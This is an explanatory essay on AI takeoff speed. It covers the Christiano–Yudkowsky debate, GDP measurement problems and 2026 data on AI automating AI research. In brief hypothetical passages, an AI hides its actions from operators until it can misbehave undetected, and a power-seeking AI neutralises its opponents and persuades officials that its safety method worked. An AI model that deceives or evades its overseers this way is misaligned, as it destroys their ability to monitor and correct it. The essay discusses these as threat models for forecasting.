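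Christiano expected people to build a weaker AGI first because it would be profitable. He argued that if a company can raise a certain sum to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train one that could only transform the world, since they would collect six months of enormous profits. He thought the basic argument had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

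This gives only the order of events, and the four-year test also depends on how long they take. Suppose each version of AI adds twice as much to annual growth as the version before, on top of ordinary growth of 3%. If a new version arrives every year, output rises about 2.4-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff passes the test. If a new version arrives every six months, output rises only about 1.5-fold in those four years, so the takeoff fails. Both cases satisfy all three steps, so the argument needs a further premise about how fast AI improves.

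Yudkowsky accepted the first step only in a sense that makes it useless as a warning. An hour before physicists in Chicago had the first nuclear reactor able to sustain a chain reaction, they had one that almost could. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower. He argued that one can always find a predecessor in hindsight, even if nobody had time to profit or learn from it.

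Yudkowsky thought the second step was invalid, because a system can contain 95% of a technology and have less than 10% of its effect. AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of proteins, but only its successor was good enough to start replacing other methods. Nobody released a digital currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also asked where to find a company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. This example is weaker than the other two, because such a company would lose its customers to Amazon, whereas a slightly worse AI built a year early has no better rival yet.

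Another of his objections is that AI could become dangerous suddenly even if its usefulness grows smoothly. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would do nothing wrong, because it would expect to get caught. A slightly better one that could hide everything would misbehave. The weaker system would therefore give people no warning, and operators might even take its restraint for a sign of good character.

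### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. Chimpanzees share most of human biology but have far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world. If AI just short of human level resembled a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, so AI would barely affect the economy until it reached human level.

Christiano answered that evolution never tried to make chimpanzees useful. It selected for survival and reproduction, and the ability to do science emerged as a side effect. Technologies often change abruptly in ways nobody is trying to improve, but more steadily in the ways designers care about. AI developers will be aiming at usefulness all along, so a system at the chimpanzee stage would be far more useful than an actual chimpanzee. Christiano thought such a system would almost certainly have given its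 owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018.

Yudkowsky replied that the comparison is evidence about which minds are possible, regardless of what evolution selected for. Selection for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals produced brains that could later build nuclear power stations, and this cannot have required very many genetic changes. So some small changes can make a huge range of abilities possible, and AI developers might find one before narrower systems have spread through the economy.

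The essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's answer, though writing it made its author only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. In the discussion that followed, participants narrowed the issue to culture, the passing on of knowledge from one generation to the next. Other species might lack culture because evolution took an odd path and missed it, or because the first traces of culture are of little use to an animal that is far from human in other ways. On the second explanation, usefulness rises abruptly, so designing for usefulness would not make progress gradual.

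A reply to the post *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* defends Christiano by arguing that evolution and people select for different things. Culture does not immediately increase biological fitness, so there was little evolutionary selection for it. But culture is useful, and people select AI systems for usefulness. This version of the argument does not depend on whether people search more cleverly than evolution does.

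We can't tell from a single evolutionary transition which of these explanations is right. AI progress since 2021 gives Christiano some support, because systems well short of AGI are worth a great deal of money, whereas an AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would not be. But a leap could still come later, and in 2021 Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised if AI had become a fairly big deal by 2031 without any AGI.

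### Regulation and slow adoption

Even a very useful system affects output only once people use it. Christiano expected the delay in deployment to shrink gradually as AI improved, from long for present AI to short for very powerful AI. Intermediate systems would then affect the economy before the very powerful ones arrived.

Yudkowsky attributed most of the delay to law and institutional habit, which better technology doesn't remove. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the time went to getting permission to sell it. An AI that designed one in an hour would change almost nothing. Cheaper building methods don't help where building houses is illegal, and perfect translation software doesn't help workers who aren't allowed to immigrate. Governments could greatly raise output by allowing more housing and migration, but they choose not to. In his view, small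 improvements don't get adopted, and only inventions powerful enough to get around the rules succeed, as Bitcoin did.

This is why Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend until the end. Many forces pull world output back towards its usual path, and a moderately clever invention can't overcome them. But a superintelligence that builds its own molecular machinery doesn't need a regulator's approval. On his view, heavier regulation of AI products could therefore mean less warning, because it would delay the economic signal without delaying the danger.

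Christiano answered with a list of things that AI could improve: factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some places might refuse to build them, but he found it improbable that the whole world would. A simple calculation supports him. If a country or bloc producing a fifth of world output grew by 50% a year while everyone else continued at 3%, world output would rise by 91% in four years, almost doubling. A few permissive countries could therefore produce most of the signal, provided their economies were large and physical investment could grow that quickly.

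Christiano had assumed that anyone who expects a world-ending AI to appear suddenly must expect the same of hugely profitable products. By the end of the exchange, he understood that Yudkowsky didn't, because Yudkowsky thought regulation and general sluggishness would block the products. That removed many of the observations that could have been used to compare the two views in advance.

### When AI starts to speed up AI research

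Feedback is a problem for Christiano's argument that mediocre self-improvers come before great ones, because it can give a small change a large effect. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. At a factor of 0.999, a chain reaction halves about every 693 generations and dies out. Raising the factor by about 0.2 percent, to 1.001, makes the reaction double every 693 generations instead.

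He also compared AI's development with human history. People took about 10,000 years, a very short time in evolutionary terms, to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI. The corresponding stage for AI might last a month, or an hour.

Christiano replied that AI research doesn't stall below a threshold, because people already keep it moving. AI adds to their work, only a little at first, and should overtake them at about the time it becomes as fast as they are. He asked why this would happen only once AI could double in capability in ten seconds, rather than when doubling took a year. By analogy, cultural change overtook biological evolution when it became as fast as evolution, without first having to become infinitely fast.

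Suppose AI contributes a tenth as much to research as people do. Its contribution would match theirs after three years and four months if it doubled every year, or in just over three weeks if it doubled every week. Christiano expected a doubling time of around a year at this crossover, since people will have watched AI improve at about that pace up to then. Yudkowsky denied that anyone could meaningfully measure this pace. He had a rough feeling that AI had moved faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020, but couldn't name the quantity that had moved faster. So they disagreed about whether people could learn anything about the speed of the crossover from the years before it.

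Even Christiano's picture becomes very fast after the crossover. He suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three months. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to one year. If inventions took more than a year to affect the economy, the benefits of the systems at the start of this series would arrive after it had ended. Output would give a useful warning only if it responded to the weaker systems that came before AI first doubled the speed of research.

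Christiano counted only the speed of the whole research system, including the delays people add. He conceded that his prediction would never come true if a human gatekeeper permanently accounted for most of those delays. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to accelerate AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day became willing. A ban or long pause in automated research could lead to such a takeoff if computers and other AI techniques kept improving in the meantime.

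### Whether trillions in investment would come first

Christiano thought no one could surprise the rest of the world with a world-ending system, mainly because so much money would be going into AI. He estimated that spending on AI research in 2021 was around $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions, mostly in hope of future profit. A small team can leap ahead in a field with little investment, as DeepMind did with its Go-playing programs, but this is much harder in an industry that has already spent trillions. Christiano also argued that years before any system could improve itself explosively in a day, there would be one that could do it in a month, and that earlier system would be the one to take off.

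Yudkowsky replied that new technologies often appear at the edge of a heavily funded field. The Wright brothers' aeroplane owed little to others' spending on vehicles, and the atomic bomb was a tiny part of all earlier military research. Investors can put a trillion dollars into AI while nobody thinks to spend $100 million on the slightly different approach that produces the decisive prototype. He said that Christiano's argument held only in a world without secrets, where every powerful actor already knows which path leads to AGI and how much it will earn.

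Events have moved towards Christiano's view. In 2021 he predicted that investment would rise rapidly and that speculation would massively raise the value of AI companies, while Yudkowsky said that his own view seemed to almost rule out trillions in revenue and investment. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at almost $1 trillion in June. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales are still far below the trillions that Christiano thought probable before the end, and a high valuation doesn't show that investors are backing the right technique. Christiano also said that he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if investment jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

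Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that a year of 10% growth in world output could be evidence for slow takeoff. Christiano thought such a year very likely before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that it would look like the beginning of what Christiano had predicted, if the growth clearly came from AI and not from recovery after a pandemic. They found no comparable evidence for fast takeoff that people could observe well before the end of the world.

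### The point of no return

Kokotajlo's objection doesn't require a sudden leap in AI. He argues that the point of no return is what matters for safety, and he expects it to be more a period than a single day. It could come before the AI responsible has done anything spectacular. It might come when developers deploy the system, when they finish training it, or years earlier if weaker systems have already pushed events toward a bad outcome.

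Advances in AI cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but possibly through different abilities and after different delays. Let G be the date when AI able to accelerate growth first exists, and L the time until output responds. Let P be the date when AI able to cause a point of no return exists, and M the time it needs to do so. The point of no return comes first if

P + M < G + L, that is, if P − G < L − M.

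If L is four years and M is six months, output accelerates before the point of no return only if the dangerous system arrives more than three and a half years after the economically powerful one. To meet the four-year test, output must also finish doubling before that point. At a steady 19% a year, doubling takes another four years, so the gap between the two systems would have to exceed seven and a half years.

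Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect L to be long and M short. To accelerate the world economy, companies have to design and test products, build factories and displace established firms. An AI seeking power might only have to neutralise the people who would stop it, whom he described in 2020 as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. If the method meant to make the AI safe had failed, the AI would only have to persuade officials that the method had worked, which plenty of respected people would already be telling them.

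High running costs could also let AI become dangerous before output accelerates. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run can't replace many workers, but it could advise a political faction. In other scenarios, rival superpowers keep their best AI off the market, or AI persuasion tools damage public reasoning so badly that people can no longer deal with the risks from AI. Not all of these scenarios require an AI with its own goals, since people who dismiss the risks could use weaker tools to win the argument.

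He takes the number of scenarios as support, since any one of them would be enough. That is reasonable up to a point, but growth could also come first in many ways, and a list of scenarios doesn't give their total probability. In 2020 he called his arguments inconclusive, but in a later review of the essay he wrote that the point of no return would probably come first, and that most of the risk from AI lies in scenarios where it does. The second claim could be true even if the first were false, because takeoffs in which growth gives a warning may be much safer.

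Kokotajlo reports that Christiano was not convinced and still expected growth to come first. On L, Christiano argued that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than past products, so companies will be able to deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. But faster AI research also shrinks P − G. If AI makes research four times as fast, six years' worth of progress takes eighteen months, while a power station may take as long to build as before. Growth will come first only if deployment speeds up at least roughly as much as research does.

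Some models in which growth accelerates first don't account for this race. In one that derives AI progress largely from computing power, the median doubling time of world output is 8.4 years when AI is five years away from being able to automate every task. It falls to 2.4 years when that point is two years away, and to about eight months when it is one year away. In this model, the acceleration provides plenty of warning, but the model assumes no delay between developing AI and deploying it.

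### European conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo cites the European empires as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and controlled the oceans through ports and forts. He thinks it was fairly clear by then which part of the world would dominate, and that people elsewhere could do little about it. Yet on the estimates he used, world output in 1700 was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Conquest could also be quick, as when Cortés took Mexico in just two years.

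Christiano has compared slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would shrink to between eighteen months and fifteen years. The precedent therefore allows for a long period in which the outcome is settled but the world economy still looks normal.

A commenter on the essay disputed the figures. Britain's population had grown by about 0.14% a year, which is enough to double it in 500 years. At that rate, the population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, but common estimates put the increase at around 50-fold. By that standard, the commenter argued, growth was already extraordinary by 1700, especially in the conquering countries. The commenter also rejected the idea that this was only recovery from earlier disasters, because growth from 1000 to 1500 was unusually fast even with the disasters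 included.

Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output, and that the case supported him less than he had thought. He still maintained that the point of no return had passed by 1700. If both claims are right, an observer in 1700 watching the leading countries would have seen the acceleration, but too late to change who came out ahead. He also acknowledged that the analogy has limits. Ships and guns won the empires, and steam engines later raised output, whereas AI might provide both power and growth.

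### What has happened in coding

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed Codex, an early AI model for writing code. Christiano expected coding assistants to start out bad and improve gradually, with income quickly reaching a level below $10 million a year and then doubling annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

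Christiano was right that AI would improve gradually. According to *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, the company's best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later its best model could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, twelve hours. Users found many of the earlier models valuable long before the latest ones existed, as the argument from weaker versions predicts.

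The money grew much faster than he guessed. Five doublings from $10 million give $320 million, a small fraction of Anthropic's revenue. Not all of that revenue comes from programmers, but Anthropic found in its research on economic use that people use Claude mainly for certain tasks, most of them related to coding. Rapid growth through visible intermediate stages fits Christiano's account of how AI develops. It fits his forecast about the four-year test less well, because growth above roughly threefold a year leaves little time for the economy to double first.

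Coding also offers evidence on deployment lag. Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the tool now produces 2.6 million public commits (saved changes to code) a week, or 4.5% of all those on GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with activity by any coding agent has more than doubled since late 2025.

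So the lag can be very short where users need no permits, new machinery or factories. This is only weak evidence for Christiano over Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky had named coding as one of the lightly regulated industries where he would bet on a sudden jump. Uptake at a similar speed in construction, medicine or transport would be much stronger evidence. Code is also an input, so more commits raise world output only if they lead to software that people value or that helps them produce other things.

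### How far AI companies run ahead of the economy

Inside Anthropic, AI already does a large part of the work of building AI. The table gives the company's own measures.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
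| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May 2026 |
| Speed-up of a program that trains a small AI model | About 3-fold, May 2025 | About 52-fold, April 2026 |
| Suggesting a better next research step than a person had taken | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to speed up the training program fourfold. In another experiment, two researchers and a group of Claude-powered agents tried to improve how a weaker AI model supervises a stronger one. In about a week, the researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best available result. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

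Most of these figures probably exaggerate the acceleration. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude itself judged the success rates on coding tasks. The comparison of next steps used 129 moments when the researcher was known to have taken a detour, so it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general. The largest gains are in carrying out work that someone else has defined, and people are still better at choosing goals.

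In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most advanced model, as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that people answering such surveys are poorly calibrated. It raised this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses Anthropic's February risk report on less capable models. METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

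A fourfold gain for each person would not make the whole company's research four times as fast. The Next Web reports that code review has become the constraint at Anthropic because Claude now writes code faster than people can check it. Experiments also need computing power. Christiano insisted in 2021 on counting such delays, and they make it unlikely that AI has yet doubled the overall speed of research in the sense he meant.

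This evidence fairly strongly favours Christiano's view of how automation would begin. He expected AI to take over AI research gradually and before any catastrophe. When Christiano spoke of AI doing all of the research, Yudkowsky said that sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world. AI has been taking over the work bit by bit for more than a year, with useful products at every stage. But full automation hasn't happened, so the evidence doesn't test what Yudkowsky expects in the final stage.

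AI writes most of the new code at a leading developer, while AI sales are still tiny next to world output, so capability is plainly ahead of economic effect. This gap supports Kokotajlo's view only weakly, because Christiano's view also implies a gap while the AI sector is this small. We could tell the two views apart if research at AI companies became several times faster overall while the economy outside them still grew by about 3% a year.

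The gap matters more the longer it lasts. Anthropic puts the current doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete at about four months. If that pace held and output responded a year after each advance, the newest systems would be three doublings ahead of those affecting growth figures. They could complete tasks of about 100 hours when growth figures reflected systems limited to about twelve. With a four-year delay, they would be twelve doublings ahead, at tasks of nearly 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue for four years, and long tasks alone don't make a system dangerous. But with AI improving this fast, a delay that would be harmless with a slowly improving technology could keep large advances from showing up in growth figures until years later.

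Computer security is an early example of a potentially dangerous AI ability arriving before growth accelerates. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Glasswing project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software around the world. Defenders can now find flaws faster than they can repair them. An attacker with the same ability could do great harm before world output changed, the order of events Kokotajlo warned about. The evidence is limited, because the people using the model were trying to fix the flaws, and finding them falls far short of the power to put events beyond human control.

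## Whether measured output tracks what AI can do, and what could be measured instead

World output can fail to reflect progress in AI even when companies deploy it immediately. Output combines cars, haircuts and software, which have no common unit, so statisticians add them up by price. When AI makes some things much cheaper but not others, the total depends heavily on which prices the statisticians use.

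The older method values every year's production at the prices of a single base year. The newer one, called chaining, calculates growth between neighbouring years at those years' prices, then multiplies the results together. Growth in a chained index is the average growth of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. If a good accounts for 10% of spending and its production rises by 5%, it adds 0.5% to output. Christiano did not say which method the four-year test uses.

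### When only half the economy gets cheaper

The table describes a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, half making software and half providing care. At first one worker produces one unit of either, so both cost the same. AI then makes software 10 or 10,000 times cheaper, while care takes as much work as before. People buy more software but have less and less use for the extra, so they spend a smaller share of their money on it. The elasticity of substitution is assumed to be one half.

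| Fall in the cost of software | Software's share of spending afterwards | Output at old prices | Chained output | Output at new prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 24% | 3.2 times | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 10,000-fold | 1% | 100 times | 3.9 times | 2.0 times |

If the price of software falls by a factor of k, output rises by a factor of √k when measured at old prices, 4/(1 + 1/√k)² in the chained index, and 2/(1 + 1/k) when measured at new prices. Chained output therefore rises less than fourfold, however cheap software gets.

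Ofer, a LessWrong user, raised this problem as an objection to Christiano's definition. If half of a basket of goods becomes far cheaper, the other half dominates the basket's price, so output hardly depends on whether the first half is 10 or 10,000 times cheaper. The column for new prices follows this reasoning. But Christiano wanted to know whether powerful AI would arrive in a world where everything was already going crazy, and for that purpose a 10-fold price drop is very different from a 10,000-fold one.

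The effect depends on demand as well as the index. If people kept spending half their money on software, chained output would rise 3.2-fold in the first case and 100-fold in the second.

The choice of prices can also change the result of the four-year test. Suppose that output is flat until year 0, and that the price of software then falls by three quarters each year for four years. During year 4, robots triple the amount of both goods that a worker can produce.

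| Start of year | Year-0 prices | Chained | Year-4 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 178 | 134 |
| 2 | 400 | 256 | 162 |
| 3 | 800 | 316 | 183 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 354 | 199 |
| 5 | 4,800 | 1,063 | 598 |
| Verdict | Fast | Slow | Fast |

The technology is the same in all three columns. At year-0 prices, output doubles in the first year, with no four-year doubling before it. In the chained index, a four-year doubling is complete about three months into year 1, and the first one-year doubling begins more than two years later. At year-4 prices, the first one-year doubling begins at about the same time as in the chained index, but output is then only 93% above its level four years earlier, so the takeoff narrowly fails to count as slow.

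### What smooth growth figures can hide

John Wentworth made a broader version of this argument in his essay *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*. American real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, yet people now own laptops and smartphones. He guessed that each of these devices would have cost at least a hundred times an average income in 1960, if anyone could have built one at all. In his example, brass becomes ten times cheaper and people use five times as much, while the price and consumption of apples stay the same. Output triples when measured at the old prices but rises by only 36% at the new ones.

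Wentworth concluded that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. He thought GDP growth would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, so its past smoothness is almost no evidence of how smooth an AI takeoff would be.

Chaining weakens this conclusion. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *what do gdp growth curves really mean* pointed out that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis had adopted chaining to deal with this kind of problem, citing the "spectacular fall in computer prices". Wentworth thought chaining made little difference over the long run, though he noted that it lets rapid growth in one sector show up for a few years, until falling prices reduce that sector's weight.

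Those few years matter most for the four-year test. The chained index in the example grows by 78% in the first year. If AI lowers the price of goods that already take up much of people's spending, a chained index will show the start of the boom and then understate how far it goes.

Constant-price figures have a different weakness, because statistical bodies periodically move the base year forward, as the World Bank did when it switched from 2005 to 2010 prices. Each change could shift the dates of the doublings, so a takeoff that looked slow at the time could look fast in the revised series.

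A new product's effect on GDP also depends on its launch price. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay imagined a pill that adds 30 healthy years of life. If the pill starts out expensive and gradually gets cheaper, growing sales give GDP a large boost. If it is very cheap from the first day, it adds little and might even lower GDP, because much of the healthcare sector would lose its work. The commenter wrote that GDP growth "has slow takeoff built in as an assumption". That goes too far, since output can jump when a valuable product spreads quickly, but many AI products do launch at low prices or free.

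Agreeing in advance on whose figures count would at least prevent later disputes. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines output as whatever statistical agencies measure, and calls growth explosive when a year's output exceeds the highest earlier figure by 30%. Because output is compared with the previous record, recoveries from disaster don't count, as they could under Christiano's wording.

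### Full automation with slow measured growth

Chaining works properly only if everyone has the same tastes and, at given prices, would spend the same share of their income on each good however large that income was. The software and care example meets this condition because its spending shares depend only on prices. Real spending shares also depend on income. Food takes up most of the income of someone close to starvation and almost none of a billionaire's.

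Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, shows in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025) how poorly measured output can track what AI can do without this condition. He describes an economy with one good, whose production grows by 2% a year. A technological advance then automates everything and makes a second good possible.

For fourteen years, productivity in both goods grows by 30% a year. People already have about as much of the first good as they want, so they use all the gains to make more of the second. By the end they consume 66 units of the second good for every unit of the first. After that, production of the first good doubles every year while productivity in the second stops growing. The first good's share of spending stays at 1/67, so output grows by 100%/67, or about 1.5% a year.

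Without the second good, growth would have risen from 2% to 30% and then to 100%, which is a slow takeoff by the four-year test. With it, growth rises from 2% to 30% and then falls to 1.5%. Output never doubles within a year, so the test does not apply, even though people are much better off with the second good than without it.

This differs from Baumol's cost disease, in which a slow-growing good that people already buy holds back total growth. In Trammell's case, even if production of every existing good exploded, new goods would still slow average growth. Jess Riedel, a commenter on the post, considered the two effects basically the same and attributed the result to the assumption about what people want. He expected AGI to bring rapid growth in real GDP as long as some people have ambitions without a natural limit, such as exploring other galaxies. He wrote that continued slow growth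 would imply something odd about human wants.

Trammell himself does not predict slow growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reports that AI typically speeds up growth in standard economic models. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026), he notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and sees no reason why robots that build robots should be limited to a lower rate. He considers it a natural central case that automating everything would make growth a million or more times faster than today's.

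But Trammell also gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, permanently limits growth before the growth rate has risen more than tenfold. Overall, he gives about an even chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times its present rate, counting only growth rates that last long enough for output to rise at least tenfold. Ten times the present rate is roughly 30% a year, far too slow for a one-year doubling. So by his estimates, there is about an even chance that the economy never sustains one-year doublings.

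Measuring output at the prices of a fixed early year would not solve the problem. Wentworth suggested using 1960 prices to gauge how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. Trammell replied that if someone found a way to make caviar very cheaply and invented a car that runs on it, GDP at today's prices might grow enormously without the world looking strange.

### How to value research that AI does on AI

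An AI company may use its best systems mainly to build better ones, selling nothing in the meantime. National accounts generally treat a company's own research as investment and value it at cost. If AI used $50 billion of computing to do work that would have required $1 trillion of human labour, the accounts would record about $50 billion.

Christiano conceded in his comment on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* that the verdict might depend on how one values AI research. He suggested that a natural approach is to treat human mental work as equally valuable in every field and price AI's work to match. He considered this a fair interpretation of his forecast, though not the most charitable.

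The more charitable definition uses "alien accountants looking at earth and assessing net present values". They would credit each new AI system with everything it would later produce, discounted for the delay. Christiano thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely on this definition.

Suppose ordinary output stays at $100 trillion a year. In the four years before growth explodes, accountants value each year's new AI systems at $10 trillion, $30 trillion, $60 trillion and $110 trillion. Total output more than doubles in four years, from $100 trillion to $210 trillion, so the takeoff counts as slow. If the accountants instead value the systems at the cost of the research behind them, and that cost is less than $1 trillion a year, measured output barely rises and the takeoff counts as fast.

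The accountants' method preserves the forecast but removes most of its value as a warning. To value a system correctly, the accountants have to know how the takeoff will turn out. A system that will go on to destroy the economy has a negative present value, but they would recognize that value as negative only if they already knew about the danger.

Share prices are the closest observable thing to such a valuation. In early 2023, Christiano put the total value of AGI as a technology in the low hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic alone was worth almost $1 trillion by June 2026. But investors can be wrong about AI, and their estimates also move with interest rates and a company's position against its rivals, so a change in market value doesn't measure the research done that year.

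### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* tried to measure takeoff by what AI can do. It distinguishes capability takeoff, which is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human ability, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly AI's effects on the world grow. Regulation could make impact takeoff slower than capability takeoff, or faster if the rules prevented AI from having any economic effect until a system forced its way past them.

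His main measure is the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. He weights tasks by how much people earned from doing them in 2020. "Readily" means the necessary changes to working practices would be profitable, and organisations could make them within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of every person doing those tasks.

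The choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary, as he admits in the summary published by Open Philanthropy, where he did the work. A few isolated successes such as self-driving vehicles could account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already have transformed the world. AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if companies used it wherever it was profitable.

Davidson estimates the interval by taking the extra "effective compute" needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks rather than 20% of them, and dividing it by how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half as much computing for the same result doubles effective compute. His best guess is that AI that can do all the tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he thought anything from 10 to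 100 million times was plausible.

The low end is based partly on biology. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and making an AI model three times larger, with training data to match, takes roughly ten times as much computing. The high end allows for the possibility that AI will be much better suited to some tasks than to others. Machines have already taken over most of the work that people did in 1700, but they are still far from doing everything.

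The speed depends on spending, chips and algorithms. In a simple version without help from AI, effective compute in the largest training run grows about threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold gap takes eight years to cross. Modelling human investment more carefully lengthens this to about twelve years. It falls to five years if AI can speed up research on software and chips, and raise output and therefore spending. When Davidson ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median was about three years. A tenth of runs took less than ten months, and a tenth took more than twelve and a half years.

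In his own probabilities, he allowed for effects that are not in the model. The probabilities are conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, and he described them as still very much in flux.

| Time from 20% to 100% | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | – |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The interval is longer for AI research because it starts earlier. Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI would already do more than a fifth of AI research by the time it could do a fifth of the work in the whole economy.

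Progress can be continuous, with no sudden breakthrough, and still cover the distance in months. The answer also depends on how hard AGI is to build. If training it took 100,000 times less computing than his median estimate, he would raise the chance of an interval under one year from 25% to 40%, because easier AGI shortens the distance and leaves more unused chips to cover it.

A three-year interval does not by itself show whether a takeoff would pass the four-year test. If AI took over tasks at an even pace and companies used it immediately, going from 20% to 100% of tasks in three years would mean going from none to all in three years and nine months. That is just short of the four years that a slow takeoff needs when production requires every task in fixed proportions. But Davidson weakly expected that, if AI was safe, its actual use would take about ten years to grow from 20% of tasks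 to over 95%. Physical inputs also limit the effect on output. In his model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold when buildings, machines and technology are held fixed.

Later work has focused more on what happens after AI can do the research itself. In 2023, Davidson guessed that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year unless people chose to slow down. Trammell reports that Davidson and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that superintelligent robots told to copy themselves would probably multiply at about the same rate as octopuses before natural resources ran short. Both claims are about what follows AGI, so they could hold whether or not output had completed a four-year doubling before AGI arrived.

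### Milestones inside AI research

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, prefers to leave the wider economy out of the definition for now. He would measure the time between the first AI that could be transformatively useful and the first that far exceeds people in general ability. He also cares about a narrower period, from AI that effectively triples research and development labour to AI that makes top human scientists obsolete by outperforming them at everything.

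He distinguishes the length of a takeoff from its smoothness. Suppose steady growth in computing power leads to superintelligence, but superintelligence needs only about three times as much computing power as the first transformatively useful AI. Progress would be perfectly smooth, and the two systems might still arrive only a year apart.

Greenblatt also doubts that output would respond in time. He does not expect world growth of around 25% a year before AI is far beyond human ability, assuming that AGI is close, that better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, and that companies don't deliberately slow down. He is not very confident in this prediction. If he is right, the four-year test would give the same result whether the capability takeoff lasted six months or two years, although the difference would matter a great deal to anyone trying to make the systems safe.

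The AI Futures Project uses similar milestones. *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario, goes from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher and then to superintelligence. The project's more recent model starts from the Automated Coder. Its takeoff estimate of a year and a half can't be compared directly with Davidson's three years, because an AI company could automate its programming before AI can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, or well after.

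### Output and its alternatives compared

| Measure | Can people observe it? | Does it move before danger? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | Yes, after a delay | Possibly not | Yes |
| Energy use | Yes | Possibly not | Yes |
| Output with AI research at present value | Only by forecasting | Yes, if the forecasts are right | Barely |
| AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks | Not directly | Very likely | In part, by testing released systems |
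| AI that has the effect of tripling research labour | Roughly, by experiment | Probably | Only with access to the company |
| Automated Coder | Yes, inside the company | Probably | Only with access to the company |

Trammell suggests energy use as one alternative measure, for people who want to know how fast civilisation is using up its available resources. It avoids the problem of prices, since a unit of energy is the same in every year. But large increases require new power stations, so energy use is likely to lag behind AI's abilities much as output does.

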